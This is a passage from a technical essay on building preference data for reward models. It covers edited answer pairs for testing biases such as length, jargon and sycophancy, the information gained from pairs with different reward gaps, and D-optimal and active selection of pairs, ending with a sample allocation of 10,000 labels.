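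Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made pairs of edited answers to test length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), using 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add more of the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites, rather than using the original answer, so that GPT-4o's general rewriting habits would affect both sides. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the researchers judged the pairs themselves because the questions required technical knowledge.

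Four reward models trained on the Skywork dataset scored the longer version higher 60 percent of the time on average, while people preferred it 34 percent of the time. The figures for jargon were 48 and 21 percent. Across all five features, the models' rankings differed from the human majority's on 39 percent of pairs. The rate was lowest for list formatting, at 13 percent.

The results for jargon show why ordinary pairs can mislead. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork training pairs, a response with jargon beat one without it 54 percent of the time. In the edited pairs, people chose the version with jargon only 21 percent of the time. Jargon probably accompanies expertise in ordinary responses, so a reward model trained on them can learn to reward the jargon itself. But part of the difference may come from the prompts, because the edited pairs used short questions from Chatbot Arena.

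Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models with additional pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the original label. For lists and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary examples. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Feature | Edited pairs added | Change in preference for the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
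|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | 750 | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. But only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, where the models' original preference had been no stronger than people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this increase to overcorrection, which is a risk of their labelling method because nobody judged the new pairs and the feature always appeared on the losing side. If people label the edited pairs,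 the feature's weight comes from their judgments instead of a fixed rule. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid most of their judges $1 per comparison, including a short written justification, so 1,600 single judgments would cost about $1,600 at that rate.

### Edits that change more than intended

An edit can change other features too. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The long version adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and a claim about stress hormones, so a preference for it could be a preference for more information. Rewriting twice doesn't fix this, because only one version has the extra information. In the published appendix, the instruction for removing list formatting is identical to the one for removing sycophancy. If this isn't a copying error, some of the supposedly unstructured answers may still have contained lists.

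Suppose people don't care about length itself, but adding 100 words also adds 0.2 units of useful information, and each unit has a weight of 1 in their preferences. A regression on the edited pairs would then give length a weight of 0.2 per 100 words. Collecting more pairs would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. A developer can measure other features before and after each edit, discard edits with large side effects, and include the remaining differences in the regression.

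Qiu and colleagues tested an easier way to hold part of a response constant. They generated responses as a branching tree, so two responses could share a beginning and differ only after a certain point. Policies trained on comparisons from these trees beat baselines an average of 65 percent of the time across three tasks. The method controls everything before the branch, but what varies after it still depends on the model, so rare features remain rare.

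Some biases take a more elaborate design to detect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of current benchmarks. To test for length bias, they compared an incorrect answer to a mathematics question with a short correct answer and a wordier version of it. An older model favored wordiness, but several newer ones penalized it, preferring the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was long. Efforts to remove the usual length bias had apparently overcorrected. The models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percent on average.

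To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it 24 to 63 percent of the time. The researchers tried to remove each bias by subtracting the corresponding direction from the model's hidden representation. This reduced the biases involving length, uncertainty and answer position with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. However, it couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

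Whether a response should agree with the user depends on whether the user is right, so a reward model can't learn to penalize sycophancy from pairs that vary only in agreement. The developer has to collect labels both for prompts where the user is right and for prompts where the user is wrong, and vary whether the response agrees in each case.

Fein and colleagues also found that rewards correlated weakly with how closely a response resembled a particular language model's style. Editing responses is a poor way to study this bias, because a single rewriting model leaves its own style on both versions. Responses from many different models provide better data.

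### The most informative gap

Once a developer has a pool of possible pairs, the remaining choice is which of them to label. The Fisher information that a pair provides about the weight of a single feature is p(1 − p)d². If the weight is 1, the feature difference d is also the reward gap, and p = σ(d). Setting the derivative of the logarithm of the information to zero gives

2/d − (2p − 1) = 0

Since 2p − 1 equals tanh(d/2), the best gap satisfies d × tanh(d/2) = 2. The solution is d ≈ 2.4, where the better response wins about 92 percent of the time.

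| Reward gap | Better response wins | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.010 | 40,400 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 6,800 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 2,030 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 910 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.283 | 1,420 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.089 | 4,500 |

The choice between near-tied responses is the hardest to predict, but it provides almost no information about the weight because it barely depends on it. Very lopsided pairs also provide little information, because the same response nearly always wins whether the weight is 1 or 1.5. *Reviving The Classics* compares such pairs to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) derives the same result for a method that updates the reward model after each comparison,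 in which a pair's influence approaches zero as the gap between its responses grows.

Smaller gaps are better when some annotators are careless. If 10 percent of the choices are random clicks, the most informative gap falls to about 2.0. A gap of 4 then provides only about a quarter of the maximum information, compared with nearly two thirds when everyone is attentive, because a choice of the much worse response is usually a careless click.

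When a reward model has several features, a pair of responses with a small reward gap can be very informative. Suppose truthfulness and clarity both have a weight of 1, and one response is 3 units more truthful while the other is 3 units clearer. The reward gap is zero, but the pair adds 0.25 × 3², or 2.25, to each feature's diagonal entry in the information matrix. But the pair gives information only about the difference between the two weights, so the dataset also needs pairs that give information about their sum.

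### Optimal and active designs

Statisticians combine these considerations in a D-optimal design, which is the set of pairs that maximizes the determinant of the total information,

det(Σ p(1 − p)ddᵀ)

where d is the vector of feature differences. In large samples, a larger determinant means a smaller joint confidence region for all the weights. Suppose a dataset provides 100 units of information about each of two features. The determinant is 100 × 100 = 10,000 if the features vary independently, but only 100² − 90² = 1,900 if their differences correlate at 0.9. A D-optimal design therefore favors wide variation in each feature as well as pairs that break up correlations. If I is the information collected so far, adding one pair multiplies the determinant by

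1 + p(1 − p) × dᵀI⁻¹d

The factor dᵀI⁻¹d is the current variance of the predicted reward gap. The best next pair has a reward gap the model can't yet predict precisely and an outcome that isn't nearly certain.

Calculating p requires the weights that the developer is trying to learn, so *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) describes such designs as only locally optimal. Active learning deals with this by working in rounds. The developer trains a model on a first batch, uses it to choose the next pairs, collects labels and retrains. For comparisons among more than two responses, the number of possible sets can make the search slow, since there are 3.9 million ways to choose 4 responses out of 100. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) speeds up the search by considering only a random part of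 the possibilities at each step. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extends optimal designs to ranked lists and proves limits on the resulting errors, but it doesn't prove that no other method could do better.

*Reviving The Classics* tested eight ways of choosing pairs, using the helpful and harmless prompts from HH-RLHF and responses from three language models. The features were the numbers in the reward model's last hidden layer. In each round, the researchers generated more than 20,000 possible pairs, chose 125 to 1,000 of them for labelling, and retrained the reward model. Reward models trained on D-optimal selections ranked new responses more accurately and gave more stable results than those trained with the other methods, including choosing the pairs closest to a tie and choosing those with the largest predicted gap. Small batches with frequent retraining worked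 best. Another reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of human fatigue or carelessness. The method also depends on good features, because it can't select for variation in a quality that the hidden layer doesn't represent.

Newer results are more favorable to large gaps. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each of about 60,000 prompts. A group of small networks predicted each response's reward and how uncertain that prediction was. Four of the six selection methods in the table below used these predictions to choose one pair per prompt, while random selection and the fixed pairing of two Qwen models did not. A large language model provided the labels. The table gives the percentage-point improvement over the starting model for a reward model, tested on RewardBench 2, and for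 a policy trained with DPO, tested on four other benchmarks.

| Pairs chosen | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Two responses that could be the best | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| One likely best and one likely worst | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| Largest plausible gap | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| Always the same large and small Qwen models | 10.0 | 13.7 |

The two methods designed to find large gaps produced far better policies than random selection, and 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs worked better than 60,000 random ones. The benefit for reward models is doubtful. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated these two methods five times, the average improvements were 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the single result for random pairs. Random selection did well partly because the 30 models differed so much that their responses already varied widely.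 A large gap isn't enough. In the last row, pairs from the same two models differed reliably in quality but had little variety, and the reward model trained on them was much worse than one trained on random pairs.

The method saves labels but not computing time, because it requires generating 30 responses for every prompt. It therefore makes sense mainly when human judgments are expensive, for example in medicine or law.

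Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties deserve more labels. Their goal is to identify the better response in every pair of a fixed pool, and small gaps are where a model is most likely to get the order wrong. Their method chooses the pair with the largest value of

uncertainty about the gap − size of the estimated gap

The method stops collecting labels for a pair once the winner is clear, even if the size of the gap is still uncertain. On HH-RLHF, it was more accurate than five other methods. D-optimal selection did well at first but then improved slowly. Choosing the pairs closest to a tie started slowly but eventually caught up.

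The disagreement is mostly about the goal. Misordering a near-tie lowers accuracy as much as any other mistake, but it affects users very little because the two responses are almost equally good. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of reward gaps, so precise weights seem more important for training a policy than the correct winner in every close pair. Zhao and Jun's method is more attractive when the reward model has to choose among several strong responses.

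### Responses that no policy would write

One objection to this variation is that it uses labels on responses that users will never see. Few policies write 900 words of jargon in reply to a simple question, and those labels could have gone to the differences that matter among current responses.

Wide variation can make a reward model worse on ordinary responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no Bradley–Terry model fits people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting one depends on which responses the developer sampled. In the earlier example, the best length was 500 words. With lengths spread evenly from 100 to 900 words, a model with a single slope for length would learn a slope of zero. It would score a 100-word response and a 300-word response equally, although 95 percent of annotators prefer the longer one. A model that can learn a curve avoids this error if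 each part of the range has enough labels.

The main reason to label unusual responses is that optimization can make them typical. For example, long answers can become common if the policy earns a higher reward for them. By then the reward model has already influenced training, so labeling a few unusual responses in advance can help more than labeling many more ordinary ones.

This argument justifies covering only the strange texts that optimization against the reward model would produce. A developer can find them by deliberately over-optimizing a temporary policy against the current reward model, then ask people to compare its outputs with normal responses. If people dislike the temporary policy's outputs, training on these comparisons corrects the reward model where optimization would exploit it.

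### An example with 10,000 labels

The following allocation shows one way to combine the three designs. It assumes one judgment per label and a developer who already has a large filtered dataset. No study has tested this allocation.

| Design | Labels | Purpose | Approximate precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slice | 3,000 | Measure restriction and test the reward model | Standard error of 0.05 for a common feature |
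| Edited pairs | 4,000 | Learn the weights of five rare or correlated features, with 800 pairs each | Standard error of 0.07 for a one-unit edit |
| Active selection | 3,000 | Reduce the remaining uncertainty in six rounds of 500 pairs | Depends on the pool and the model's features |

The slice comes first because its results determine which features to edit. Length doesn't need edited pairs if it varies almost as much in the filtered data as in the slice and has the same weight in both. A feature that differs in only 2 percent of random pairs is a better candidate, since 800 edited pairs give as much information about it as 40,000 random ones.

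Researchers can also split the 800 pairs for a feature between two situations, such as summaries and stories, or users who are right and users who are wrong. The weight estimated in each situation then has a standard error of about 0.1, which is small enough to detect the difference described earlier between a length weight of −0.6 for summaries and 0.4 for stories.

The pool for active selection would include ordinary policy responses, responses from other models and some from the temporary policy. The developer should keep the slice out of training and use it as the test set. The other 7,000 pairs are chosen to vary more than the target population, so testing on them would give a misleading accuracy.

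At $1 per judgment, the labels would cost $10,000, not counting computing time or the work of checking edits. A developer without other preference data should put more of the budget into random pairs, since active selection needs a reasonable first model. If the policy later changes a lot, a new slice is more useful than another round of edits, because the old slice no longer represents the responses the reward model has to score.
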